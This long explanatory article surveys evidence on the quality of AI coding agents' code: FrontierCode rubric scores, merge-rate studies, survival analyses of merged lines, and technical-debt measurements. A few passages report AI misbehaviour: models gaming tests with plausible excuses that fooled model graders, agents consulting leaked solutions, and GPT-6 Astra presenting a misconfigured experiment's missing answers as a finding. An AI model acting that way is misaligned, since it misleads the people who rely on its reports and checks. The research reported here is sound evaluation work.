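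Suppose one of these rubrics gives 60 points for blockers and 40 for everything else. An attempt that clears all the blockers and earns half of the other points scores 80%. An attempt that misses even one blocker scores zero, however well written it is. If an agent makes five attempts, and two score 80% while three score zero, its pass rate is 40% but its score is 32%. The share of changes that a maintainer would merge, as the rubric defines it, is therefore at least as high as the FrontierCode score and usually higher.

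Lu and colleagues also run the agent's own tests on the old code, where the tests have to fail. Suppose an agent repairs the New Year fault in the shop's discount function and adds a test that a discount code valid until 31 July still works on 9 June. The faulty function passes that test too, so the test doesn't confirm the repair. A test of a purchase on 20 December with a code valid until 10 January fails on the old function and passes on the new one.

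SWE-bench applies the same idea to human-written tests, while FrontierCode applies it to the agent's tests. It is an easy way to catch empty tests, but a test can fail on the old code, as required, and still be wrong. For example, the agent could write a test that wrongly requires discount codes to stop working at the start of their last day. The old function, which accepts codes on their last day, would fail it. A test can also fail on the old code just because it calls a function that did not exist yet.

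### A warning printed in two ways

One FrontierCode task comes from jsonschema, a C++ project whose code printed warnings in many places. The agent had to create a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that adds the prefix "warning:" and sends the message to standard error, the channel programs use for error messages. It then had to use this function wherever the project printed a warning.

Some of the warnings run over several lines. The maintainer wanted the whole message to go through the new function, but Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through it. With a made-up message, the two versions look like this:

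```cpp
// What the maintainer wanted
LOG_WARNING() << "This option deletes identifiers.\n"
              << "Some tools may reject the file.\n";

// What Claude Opus 4.8 tended to write
LOG_WARNING() << "This option deletes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Some tools may reject the file.\n";
```

In C++, `std::cerr` is the name for standard error. `LOG_WARNING()` currently writes to the same place, so both versions print exactly the same text.

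Suppose the project then decides to save warnings in a log file. A maintainer edits `LOG_WARNING()` once, expecting to redirect every warning. In the first version, the whole message goes to the file. In the second, only the first line does, and the rest still appears on the screen, where it makes little sense alone. The compiler reports no problem. A test that runs the code would expose the difference only if it changed `LOG_WARNING()` first, and few people write tests like that.

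The rubric treats this as a blocker, so an otherwise correct solution scores zero. That may be stricter than many reviewers would be. In an ordinary review, the maintainer would leave a comment and the agent would fix it in a minute. Opus 4.8 also followed the request on a literal reading, since it was asked to use the function for messages that begin with "warning:" and the later lines have no such prefix. But the task was meant to gather all warnings in one place, and this version leaves half of each message outside. The example illustrates Marcus's distinction very clearly, because the fault has no effect until somebody changes the code.

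### The scores from June to October

Cognition has released several versions of the benchmark, and version 1.0 had three sets of tasks. Extended is the full set of 150, Main is the hardest 100 and Diamond is the hardest 50. The same model can therefore have several correct scores that differ widely, depending on the version and task set.

| Version and set | When | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
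| 1.0 Diamond | June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.4% |
| 1.0 Main | June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.3% |
| 1.0 Extended | June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.8% |
| 1.1 Main | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 53.4% |
| 1.1 Main | October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% |
| 2.0 | October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% |

Opus 4.8 was the best model in June on all three sets. GPT-5.5 came second on Diamond with 6.3%, though it used as little as a quarter of the tokens.

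Because the sets overlap, the scores for Opus 4.8 can be used to estimate how it did on each third of the tasks. It averaged 13.4% on the hardest 50 and 34.3% on the hardest 100, so it must have averaged about 55% on the middle 50. The same reasoning gives about 87% on the easiest 50. These figures are approximate because Cognition reports each model at whichever reasoning setting gave the best result, and that setting may differ between sets. Even so, the model did so much better on the easiest tasks that the Diamond score alone is a poor guide to its performance on routine work.

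Version 1.1 dropped the Diamond set. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, it also gives a zero to any run in which the agent used the internet unfairly, for example by consulting a source that contained the solution. The rise from 34.3% to 53.4% between June and July therefore reflects both a better model and a revised benchmark. Within version 1.1, the leading score on Main rose only from 53.4% for Opus 5 in July to 54.6% for Opus 5.5 in October, according to LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results.

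Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) then made the tasks harder. The reference solutions change 89% more lines than those in version 1.1, and the tasks have 43% more blockers. Many of the new requirements concern thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. The Django agent that updated `escape()` but not `urlize()` failed in a similar way.

Opus 5.5 scored 9 points lower on version 2.0 of the benchmark than on version 1.1, and GPT-6 Astra dropped about 10 points, from 53.3% to 42.8%. Weaker models lost much more. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. It had been only 10 points behind the leader on version 1.1, so that version may have hidden a real difference in how well the models handle loosely specified work.

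### How far to trust FrontierCode

Cognition, which sells coding agents, introduced version 2.0 by saying that its experience with Devin suggests the problem is "far from solved". The company gains if customers think ordinary benchmarks overrate its competitors' models, but it would hardly want them to conclude that agents can't write mergeable code. The results don't look especially self-serving. SWE-2, apparently one of Cognition's own models, came third of the eight models on version 1.1, with 50.0%, and sixth on version 2.0, with 23.9%.

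A bigger problem is that outsiders can't check the tasks. Cognition keeps them private so that models don't learn the solutions in training, which is sensible given what happened to SWE-bench Verified. But this means others can't judge whether the rubrics are fair, and Epoch AI labels version 1.1 "Not enough info". Lu and colleagues claim an 81% improvement in accuracy over SWE-Bench Pro, but they describe this in one place as accepting fewer wrong solutions and in another as also rejecting fewer correct ones. SWE-Bench Pro is also a weak baseline, since OpenAI found about 30% of its tasks broken.

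Lu and colleagues grade the code with ordinary tests where these can settle a question, and use a language model to judge matters such as readability and whether the code follows the project's conventions. Another model adapts the tests when a solution's function names differ from those in the tests. This avoids the false rejections that were a problem in SWE-bench, but the model could also change a test so that faulty code passes.

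To test the rubric, each task's author had to try to cheat it with a deliberately bad solution, then write a good solution unlike the official one to see whether the rubric wrongly rejected it. The author also wrote four solutions of different quality to check that the scores separated them. Lu and colleagues do not report how often the model graders agree with maintainers who review the same code. Without that figure, a difference of a point or two between models means very little. The models that Zhong and colleagues used to detect test gaming were sometimes misled by plausible excuses, and a model that grades readability might be misled just as easily.

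FrontierCode's results are also harder to interpret than METR's, because Cognition has published no score for human contributors. The rubrics may well be stricter than the projects' own standards. In 80% of the version 2.0 tasks, the official solution differs from the change that the project merged. Cognition's reviewers often found edge cases that the original changes had overlooked, and one original contained a security vulnerability. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of human changes, so some human pull requests would surely score zero on FrontierCode too. A score of 45.5% leaves plenty of room for improvement, but nobody knows how many of the remaining 54.5 points a competent engineer would earn in a single attempt.

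### An employer's standard

Cognition's October results include neither Claude Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra. Epoch AI has tested both by giving them its own employees' work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch AI graded the output by the standards it applies to its staff.

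Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra performed best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. Still, Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. It had already removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

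One failure resembles code that passes its tests but is incorrect. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. In a case like this, a program can finish and produce tidy results, and a reviewer has to know what the experiment was for to notice the problem.

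In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including those two, met the standard. Most of this work is not programming, so the result is weaker evidence about code than FrontierCode's. But it suggests that reviewers would still have something to fix in the newest models' work.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

METR and Cognition both measured what maintainers would do under test conditions. GitHub publicly records what people actually merge, but it is hard to learn much about a model from those records because different people use different models for different work. A US export control directive in June 2026 unintentionally offered a way around this problem. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and three days later the directive cut off all access to it for 19 days. Most of its users went back to Claude Opus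 4.8, which scored 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro.

In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in those first three days. Claude Code can label a pull request with the name of the model that helped write it, so Hua could see when the developers switched models. Fable 5's share of their labeled pull requests fell from 82.3% to 0.9%, then rose to 26.9% once access returned.

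Hua compared them with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but not Fable 5. The method, called difference-in-differences, removes changes that affected both groups. In an invented example, the share of pull requests merged within a week falls from 94% to 91% among Fable 5 users when they lose the model, and from 92% to 90% in the other group over the same days. Two of the three points lost would then reflect something general, such as a holiday, and only one could be due to losing the model.

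Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by 1.4 percentage points, averaged over the periods before and after the suspension. The 95% confidence interval ran from −1.4 to +4.3 points, so the true effect could easily be zero. Developers with access used Fable 5 for only some of their work, so the effect per pull request that used it could be larger. Hua estimated it at 2.7 points, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0.

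Five ordinary model upgrades gave a similar result. Among 1,208 developers who switched to a newer model, the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2). They didn't merge noticeably more pull requests per week either, and their changes failed automatic checks about as often as before.

The merge rate had little room to rise, so it is a poor test of whether better models write better code. In the week before upgrading, developers were already merging about 95% of their pull requests, and more than four in five had merged every one. Hua suspects that people mostly give agents tasks that the older model could already do. If so, a stronger model's advantage on hard problems would not appear in these figures.

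The results are even weaker evidence of what maintainers would accept. Hua checked who had merged 2,019 of the pull requests and found that 95% were merged by their own author. In 90%, nobody else had approved the change. The typical pull request was merged less than half an hour after it was opened. These developers were deciding whether their own work was finished, and they could revise it with the agent as many times as they liked first. METR's maintainers were judging a stranger's first attempt, so a merge rate above 90% on GitHub doesn't contradict their rejection of roughly half the changes that passed the tests.

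The sample is also unusual, as only about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests name the model in their description. Merge rates can also mislead when researchers pool different projects. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examined pull requests for the files that configure servers and networks. Across all projects, pull requests from undisclosed agents had a merge rate 1.6 percentage points higher than those from humans, but within the same project, agents' pull requests had a lower merge rate. Both results would be possible if the agents were more active in projects that also merge a larger share of human-written pull requests.

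Hua checked whether developers undid merged changes within 30 days. They undid 17 of 5,878, or 0.3%, and the rate was the same for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. The count includes only formal reversals, so a faulty change that a developer left in place and repaired in a later pull request still counts as a success.

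## What happens to the code after it is merged

Researchers follow each line of a merged change through the project's history to find faults that developers repair in later pull requests. They record who first changes or deletes the line, when and why.

### Following a line

A project's history is a series of commits, each a saved set of edits with a date, an author and a short message. Suppose the coding agent's forty lines for expiring discount codes enter the shop's codebase on 1 June. On 20 December an engineer rewrites six of them, with the message "fix codes that expire in January". Those six lines lasted 202 days before a person changed them to fix a fault. If the study ends on 31 December, we know only that the other 34 lines lasted at least 213 days.

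Survival analysis, a set of methods best known from medicine, can use these incomplete records. A line counts as long as researchers can observe it unchanged, then drops out of the calculation. The usual result is a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly developers change lines in two groups.

For example, a codebase might start a week with 1,000 unchanged lines written by people and 500 written by AI agents. During the week, developers change 10 of the human-written lines (1%) and 4 of the AI-written ones (0.8%). The hazard ratio for AI-written code is 0.8 ÷ 1, or 0.8. If both rates held for 26 weeks, developers would change about 23% of the human-written lines and 19% of the AI-written ones. A ratio above 1 would mean that AI-written lines change sooner. If the 95% confidence interval includes 1, the data are consistent with no difference.

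Developers sometimes change good code and leave faulty code alone. When the shop launches its phone app, a developer may move a good expiry rule into the shared pricing code. Developers may leave a faulty line unchanged because nobody has noticed the fault yet or because they are afraid to change the code. Researchers therefore sort changes by purpose. Corrective maintenance fixes faults, while other changes add features, tidy the code or adapt it to new environments.

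Researchers usually infer the purpose of a change from its commit message, which can mislead. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) describes a commit that changed 128 lines written by the coding agent Devin. Its message begins with "fix", so a simple word search would count all 128 lines as repaired, but the commit only restyled them to satisfy an automatic check.

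### Similar rates of change, but more repairs

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked the lines of code added to 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026. All had used AI agents for at least three months. It compared agents' lines with human-written lines in the same project and adjusted for file type.

Developers changed agent-written and human-written code at similar rates overall (hazard ratio 1.11, interval 0.85 to 1.45). But agents' lines received corrective maintenance at a rate about 46% higher, and bug fixes accounted for most of the difference. Within 180 days, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of the human-written ones. Human-written lines more often changed for other reasons, such as formatting and preparing releases.

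When Rahman and colleagues cite this result, they give the corrective hazard ratio as 1.49, which would be 49% more rather than 46%. Both figures come from Xia and Miller's paper, which used two models that differ in how they count lines changed for other reasons. Suppose a project merges 1,000 lines, and developers have already rewritten 200 of them to add features. In the next week they fix faults in 8 of the remaining 800. The Cox regression behind the 1.49 divides 8 by the 800 lines that are still unchanged and gets 1%. The Fine-Gray regression behind the 46% keeps the 200 rewritten lines in the total, so it divides 8 by all 1,000 and gets 0.8%.

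The Cox figure describes how often surviving lines need a repair, and the Fine-Gray figure is closer to the share of all merged lines that end up repaired. The choice hardly matters here, because the intervals are almost the same, at 1.05 to 2.12 for Cox and 1.02 to 2.08 for Fine-Gray. With either figure, the true excess could be anywhere from a few percent to a little over 100 percent.

Static analysis produced 14% more security warnings per line for agents' code than for human code, and 51% more of the severe ones. Agents also introduced 10% more known vulnerabilities through dependencies (the packages of other people's code that a program relies on), and 15% more of the most serious ones.

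Xia and Miller also compared each project with itself from month to month. When the agents' share of the codebase was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the following month was a repair were about 8% higher. If 30% of commits had been repairs, an 8% increase in the odds would raise that share to about 31.6%. The increase was similar when they counted only commits by people, so people were making at least some of the extra repairs. Something else, such as a rush to release a product, could still have increased both the use of agents and the number of bugs.

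### Projects that merge without review

Projects varied widely around the average, so Xia and Miller calculated a separate hazard ratio for each of 177 projects and compared it with six project characteristics. Only the share of pull requests merged without review had a statistically significant association with the ratio. For each 10-percentage-point rise in that share, the maintenance burden of agents' code relative to human code was about 6% higher.

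The 6% comes from an estimate that the hazard ratio would be 1.75 times as high in a project that reviewed nothing as in one that reviewed everything. Divided into ten equal compounding steps, that is an increase of about 5.8% for each 10-point rise. The interval around the 1.75 estimate runs from 1.01 to 3.04, so the effect of a 10-point rise could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 12%.

This burden includes changes made for any reason, so the result doesn't show that unreviewed code needed more repairs, although reviewers could plausibly have caught some faults before the merge. A team that skips review may also be building a young product that it rewrites constantly. All six characteristics together explained only 6% of the variation between projects. The burden was higher, though not significantly, where more of the changed files were tests. This seems to contradict Xia and Miller's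 statement that weak testing, like missing review, is associated with a higher burden.

### The same lines, analyzed 88 ways

Rahman and colleagues examined how much such results depend on the method. They tracked 854,139 lines of code until the end of 2025. These lines came from 2,802 pull requests merged into 215 open-source projects by the end of July that year. The researchers compared agents' code with human code in 88 analyses, each using a different combination of reasonable methodological choices.

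The researchers separated Devin, which teams give whole tasks, from four agents that usually work under a developer's supervision: GitHub Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code. Code from the supervised agents lasted longer than human code in 24 of 44 analyses. Nineteen showed no clear difference, and in one the agents' code changed sooner. The researchers also shuffled the labels showing who had written each pull request, and the shuffled data rarely produced as many results in one direction. Copilot accounted for most of the effect. Its lines were about a third less likely to change at any given time than human-written lines in the same projects.

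For Devin, the answer depended on the method, as these estimates show.

| How the comparison counts Devin's code | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Every line once | 0.90 | 0.43 to 1.89 |
| Every line once, without Devin's largest pull request | 1.42 | 0.87 to 2.34 |
| Every pull request once | 1.19 | 0.91 to 1.55 |
| Every block of neighboring lines once | 1.56 | 1.07 to 2.28 |
| Every line once, compared only within the same project | 1.06 | 0.41 to 2.08 |

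One pull request explains much of the variation. It added 36,537 lines, about 42% of all Devin's lines in the study, and developers changed only 4.8% of them. It dominates the result when every line has equal weight, which is a valid way to describe the typical line. Giving every pull request equal weight is also valid, but it describes the typical contribution, and this pull request then matters no more than a two-line correction.

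How researchers calculate the uncertainty matters even more. The commit that restyled 128 of Devin's lines reflects one decision by one project, but a simple model counts it as 128 independent pieces of evidence. Treating lines as independent made the confidence intervals for Devin about 50 times too narrow. Under that assumption, 15 of the 22 analyses comparing Devin's code with human code across all projects found that Devin's code changed sooner. Only 3 found this when the model allowed for lines in the same project changing together, about as many as with the shuffled labels.

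None of the 22 comparisons within projects found a difference between Devin's code and human code. But only 31 projects contained both, so the main comparison could reliably detect only about a threefold difference. That comparison can't show that Devin's code lasts as long as human code.

Some measurement errors would affect the results for any agent. If a researcher tracks lines by their number in the file, one new line at the top makes every line below it appear to have changed. On a sample of the same code, this method recorded changes to 64.5% of human-written lines, compared with 29.0% when lines were tracked by content. In a manual check, only about 36% of the changes recorded by line number were real.

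Generated files and files copied in from elsewhere distort measurements of how long code lasts, because projects replace them all at once. Including them raised the share of changed lines in human code from 25.0% to 46.5%, mostly because of one file. This made agents' code appear to last far longer than human code, though the rate of change in agents' code had barely moved.

### How well the repair result holds up

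These problems mostly affect measurements of how soon lines change. The corrective-maintenance result also depends on how researchers classify the reason for each change. Rahman and colleagues compared keyword rules with three language models that read each commit, and measured how well each method agreed with a person's labels, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The keyword rules scored 0.38. The language models scored about 0.7, which is roughly how well two people agreed with each other.

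They then repeated Xia and Miller's analysis of corrective maintenance on their own data. Agents' code received less corrective maintenance than human code under the keyword-based labels (hazard ratio 0.68) and more under the language models' labels (1.37), but neither result was statistically significant.

This weakens the 46% finding but doesn't refute it. The language models' labels are more reliable, and 1.37 is close to Xia and Miller's 1.49. Xia and Miller also used a better classifier than simple keyword rules. It sent unclear commits to a language model, and its agreement with a person's labels on 100 commits was 0.94. But when Rahman and colleagues corrected for classification errors, repairs made up about a quarter of the commits that changed code from each group (supervised agents, Devin and people). If agents' code does need more repairs, the difference was too small or too uneven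 to detect reliably in their data.

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for repairs more directly, by searching for later pull requests that fixed a particular merged change within 30 days. They used a language model, whose judgments were checked against people's, to decide whether each later pull request repaired that change or merely touched the same file. They found such a fix for 3.68% of agents' pull requests and 2.34% of human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests, with an interval from 1.10 to 2.39.

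That figure may be too high. The researchers searched for fixes only among pull requests in their dataset, which includes far more work by agents than by people. They found that people made most of the fixes to human code and agents made most of the fixes to agents' code, so the search could have missed more fixes to human code than to agents' code.

*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) suggests the opposite. In the 3,238 commits it examined, changes to AI-generated files mostly added features, while changes to human-written files mostly fixed bugs. But it inferred the purpose of each change from commit messages, and its classification of whole files was crude because a file can have several authors. On balance, agents' code probably did need somewhat more repair in this period, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

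### Who makes the later changes

Rahman and colleagues found that people made 87.7% of the commits that changed agents' code. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* puts the figure at about 83%. Yet Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 69.6% of the fixes to agents' pull requests came from the same agent.

The last figure covers only confirmed fixes within a month, while the others cover all kinds of changes over longer periods. It probably also overstates the agents' share, since the search would have missed many fixes by people. Rahman and colleagues counted the changes in several ways, and each time found that people made most of them.

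But their 87.7% may overstate the human share. They identified authors mainly by the account that made the commit, and Codex's commits usually appear under the developer's own account. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of these commits carried any sign of Codex, so some of the changes counted as human were probably AI-written.

Xia and Miller, whose data run to May 2026, also looked for agents' names in commit messages. They attributed to agents nearly half of the changes to agent-written lines, though people still did more than half of the bug fixing. The higher figure may reflect growing use of agents as well as the different method.

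Different agents also change their own code for different reasons. Devin changed its own code a median of 2.8 days after the merge, and 14 of the 20 changes that Rahman and colleagues examined continued the original task or a series of similar tasks. Copilot changed its own code after a median of 42 days, and 14 of the 20 changes examined were later maintenance. Early changes to Devin's code may therefore reflect how teams divide up its work more than faults in the code.

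### Differences between agents

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared five agents using pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. Within 90 days, projects reverted 6.1% of the changes from Codex, 14.5% from Devin and 11.5% from people. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were close to the human rate. A single average for AI-written code would hide the difference between Codex and Devin.

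These rates are far above the 0.3% that Hua found over 30 days, and the longer period is unlikely to explain all of the gap. For each pull request, Kraishan took the file it had changed most and looked for commits to that file whose messages mentioned a revert. Such a commit could have undone someone else's work in the same file. Many of Codex's pull requests also came from projects that contributed no human pull requests, so the comparison was partly between different projects.

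Kraishan also counted later commits to that file for every 100 lines in the original change. The median was 0.5 for Claude Code and 5.3 for people. Claude Code's median pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people, and this difference in size alone would produce a nearly tenfold gap if both received the same number of later commits. When Rahman and colleagues applied a similar measure to their data and accounted for the project, no agent differed significantly from people.

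Security results also varied between agents. Kraishan found suspicious patterns, such as passwords written into the code, in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of human ones. Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, though its larger changes gave such patterns more chances to appear. The lower average for agents conflicts with Xia and Miller's result. However, the two studies used different tools and periods, and Kraishan counted affected pull requests instead of warnings per line.

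### Author, task and project

In all of these studies, teams chose whether to assign the code to an agent or a person, so the studies can't fully separate the effect of the author from the effects of the project and the kind of task. The project alone can create a large difference. Suppose that within six months developers change 40% of the lines in a busy project and 10% in a quiet one, whoever wrote them. If agents wrote 800 lines in the busy project and 200 in the quiet one, while people wrote 200 and 800, developers will change 340 of the agents' lines and 160 of the human-written ones.

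Comparing code within each project solves this problem but doesn't account for differences between tasks. If the shop gives its agent the checkout page, which changes every month, and its engineers keep the stable payment code, the agent's lines will change sooner however good they are. In an earlier study, *Will It Survive?* (2026), Rahman, Begoug and Shihab compared code within the same project and broad type of task, such as bug fixes or new features. The supervised agents' code still lasted longer, with a hazard ratio of 0.77. But correcting a spelling mistake and repairing a payment system both count as bug fixes, and developers may have given agents the easier ones.

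It is also hard to tell whether an agent or a person wrote the code. When the same researchers checked 325 merged pull requests attributed to agents, both an agent and a person had made substantial changes in about 22%, and people had made all the substantial changes in another 6%. Some code attributed to people was also written by AI, and developers can use AI without leaving any trace. These misattributions probably make AI-written and human-written code look more alike than they are.

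Researchers could separate these influences by randomly assigning comparable tasks in the same projects to agents and people, then tracking the merged code, but none of these studies did so. Such a study would take months to show which lines needed repair, and by then developers might be using newer models.

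## Duplication, complexity and technical debt

Code without faults can still carry technical debt, which slows later changes. Ward Cunningham introduced the comparison with debt in 1992, in a report on WyCash, a program for managing investment portfolios. He argued that shipping a first version early is like taking out a loan. It does little harm if the team soon rewrites the code to reflect what it has learned. If the team never does, working on that code takes a little extra effort each time, like interest on the loan.

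MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI* (2025) explains that the principal of technical debt is the work of restructuring the code, and the interest is the added complexity that slows maintenance until somebody does that work. The article compares using AI-written code to borrowing at a much higher interest rate, and supports this judgment with interviews with developers. One developer said the debt grows because nobody fixes it, so it causes emergencies that leave no time to fix it.

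### Five copies of one rule

Suppose the online shop's coding agent has written the expiry rule for discount codes in five places: the checkout page, the phone app, the basket preview, the customer-service tool and the program that sends reminder emails. All five copies are correct. The shop then decides that every discount code should work for one extra day.

If finding, changing and testing each copy takes an hour, changing all five takes five hours. Changing a single shared function would take one, so the interest is four hours. The developer might also miss a copy. Suppose the request mentions the checkout page, and the developer has a 95% chance of finding each of the other four copies. The chance of finding them all is 0.95 to the power of 4, or about 81%, which leaves a 19% chance of missing at least one. If a miss leads to ten hours of complaints and investigation, that risk adds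 almost two hours to the average change, for a total of nearly seven.

Replacing the copies with a shared function might take six hours, which is the principal. If the rule changes only once, the total is about seven hours whether or not the copies are replaced first. If it changes twice, replacing them first takes eight hours in total instead of about fourteen. If the rule never changes again, the six hours are wasted.

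The tests may not reveal a missed copy. If the agent wrote separate tests for each copy, the tests for the missed one still check the old rule and pass.

### What the tools can count

Researchers can't measure the interest on technical debt from the code alone, because it depends on future changes. They therefore count features that tend to make code harder to change, and mostly use static analysis to do so.

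Duplication is the most obvious of these, but the count depends on the definition. SonarQube, a widely used analysis tool, usually requires at least ten matching statements in a row or 100 matching tokens. The shop's rule can fit on one line, so SonarQube would not count its five copies. Tools that compare text also miss code that does the same job in different words. The clean and tangled repairs of the shop's discount function give the same results for ordinary dates but share almost no text.

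Cyclomatic complexity counts the routes through a piece of code. For a single function, it is one plus the number of decisions, such as `if` statements and loops. SonarQube's cognitive complexity is meant to reflect how hard code is to understand, so it adds a penalty when one decision is nested inside another. The three versions of the discount function score as follows.

| Version of `code_is_valid` | Right for every date in 2026 and 2027? | Cyclomatic complexity | Cognitive complexity |
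|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with the New Year fault | No | 3 | 2 |
| Clean repair | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Tangled repair | Yes | 4 | 5 |

Both measures correctly rank the clean version as simplest, but they also rank the faulty function as simpler than the tangled one that works. A function may be complicated because its task is, and the complexity does little harm if nobody ever needs to change the function.

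In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) ran SonarQube, a static analysis tool whose warnings include some false alarms, on code before and after 1,210 merged bug fixes by AI agents. About 16% of the fixes introduced at least one problem, most often repeated pieces of text, overly complex functions or unused inputs. SonarQube's estimated repair time was 145 hours in total, or about seven minutes for each of the 1,210 fixes.

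That is an estimate of the principal, and it leaves out the work the shop would have to do each time the expiry rule changed. The study also had no human-written fixes for comparison, so we can't tell from it whether seven minutes is a lot. Totals like these can depend heavily on a few large changes. One pull request, for example, accounted for 233 of the 331 problems in Cursor's 40 fixes. The agents did not differ significantly per thousand changed lines.

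### Cursor in 806 projects

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of technical debt with a comparison group. It covers 806 open-source projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. Cursor lets developers save instructions for the AI in a settings file, and the researchers dated each project's adoption by when such a file first appeared.

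Projects that adopt a new tool may already be growing faster than others, so the researchers matched each adopter with three projects in the same programming language that had seemed about as likely to adopt Cursor, judging by their age and their activity over the previous months. Many adopters shared a match, so there were 1,380 comparison projects in total. The researchers then fitted a model using only data from projects and months without Cursor, and used it to predict how each adopter would have developed without the tool. The estimated effect is the difference between that prediction and what happened.

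The table gives the average effect after adoption, with 95% intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Measure | Estimated change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +2.6% | −6% to +12% |
| Lines added per month | +28.6% | +4% to +58% |
| Static analysis warnings | +30.3% | +18% to +44% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% | −2% to +17% |
| Cognitive complexity of the codebase | +41.6% | +27% to +57% |

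The average for lines added doesn't show how brief the increase was. Projects added three to five times as many lines as expected in the first month, but that gain had disappeared after two months, while the increases in warnings and complexity lasted.

More code brings more warnings and more total complexity. In a second analysis, which tracked the same measures monthly and controlled for codebase size, adopting Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher. So the problem seems to come mostly from projects accumulating code faster, and less from the code itself being more complicated. He et al. suggest that training may prioritize passing tests over readability, though they can't test this with their data.

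The paper's abstract calls the growing debt a major factor in the later slowdown, but its own estimates make that doubtful. Complexity would have to increase roughly threefold, or warnings fivefold, to cancel the speed that Cursor added, and the observed increases were far smaller. The researchers think many developers probably also became frustrated with Cursor and used it less. In months when developers were still editing Cursor's settings, their projects kept some of the extra speed.

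Complexity and warnings increased more in projects where Cursor users wrote most of the code, which makes it more likely that Cursor caused the increases. But the typical project had only three contributors, and a company with mandatory reviews might have caught more of the problems. Almost half of the adopters also showed signs of using other AI tools, and some comparison projects may have used them too. The study therefore measures the effect of adding Cursor to ordinary practice in 2024 and 2025, with the models of that time.

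### Copies in different words

He and colleagues found no clear rise in duplication, but SonarQube could have missed reworded copies. Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, looked for such copies in 617 pull requests to crewAI, a Python project. They used a model that turns each function into a list of numbers, so that functions with similar purposes get similar lists even if their wording differs. They compared every new function with all the existing ones and gave each pull request the score of its closest match. If a pull request adds three functions whose closest matches score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, its score is 0.7.

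The average was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people, so the agents' average was 1.87 times as high. The usual measures showed little of this difference. Across 3,858 pull requests to popular Python projects, agents and people added similar numbers of lines, and complexity was also similar.

The scores measure similarity, not the share of copied lines, so they don't show that 29% of the agents' code was redundant. Because the method keeps only the closest match, a pull request that adds many functions also has more chances of a high score. crewAI is also a single project, and its agents and contributors may be unusual.

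Huang and colleagues also used a language model to classify the emotions in reviewers' comments. Comments on pull requests from agents were more often neutral or joyful, and less often angry or disgusted, than comments on those written by people. They suspect that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less watchful, so they miss duplicated code.

That is possible, but the study doesn't show it. The comments came from the larger set of projects, and the researchers did not check whether reviewers had noticed the redundant functions. Reviewers may see no point in getting angry with a machine. Comments on agents' work were also more often sad, which is some evidence against the idea that reviewers were pleased with it.

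### A study that has yet to report results

A better comparison would give agents and people the same tasks. Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) plan to do this on a large scale in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*. The paper is a registered report, in which researchers publish their methods and predictions before they collect the data, so despite its title it has no results yet.

The researchers will draw on 450 mature open-source projects with about 628,000 recorded issues. They will return a project to its state just before a developer fixed an issue, ask an agent to fix the same issue, and run static analysis on both results. They will use three models (GLM-5, Qwen3.5-397b and Kimi K2.5) and only human fixes from before 2021, when AI was very unlikely to have written them. Giving agents the same issues that developers fixed removes a weakness of the studies of merged code, in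 which teams chose which tasks to give to agents.

To estimate how debt builds up, the researchers will add the differences between the agents' fixes and the human ones to each project's recorded history, release by release. If an agent's fixes add two more units of complexity than the human fixes in each of ten releases, its version of the project ends up 20 units more complex. An agent maintaining a real project would have to work on code it had already complicated, which might make its later fixes worse, though it might also tidy some of that code up. The simulation can't capture either effect, because every fix starts from a codebase that people maintained. The models may also have seen some of the old fixes during training.

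Coppola and colleagues accept that their measures are approximations and cite earlier work showing that tools for detecting technical debt often give conflicting results. Even a clear result would not show how much more time the next developer would need to work on the code.

### When another developer takes over

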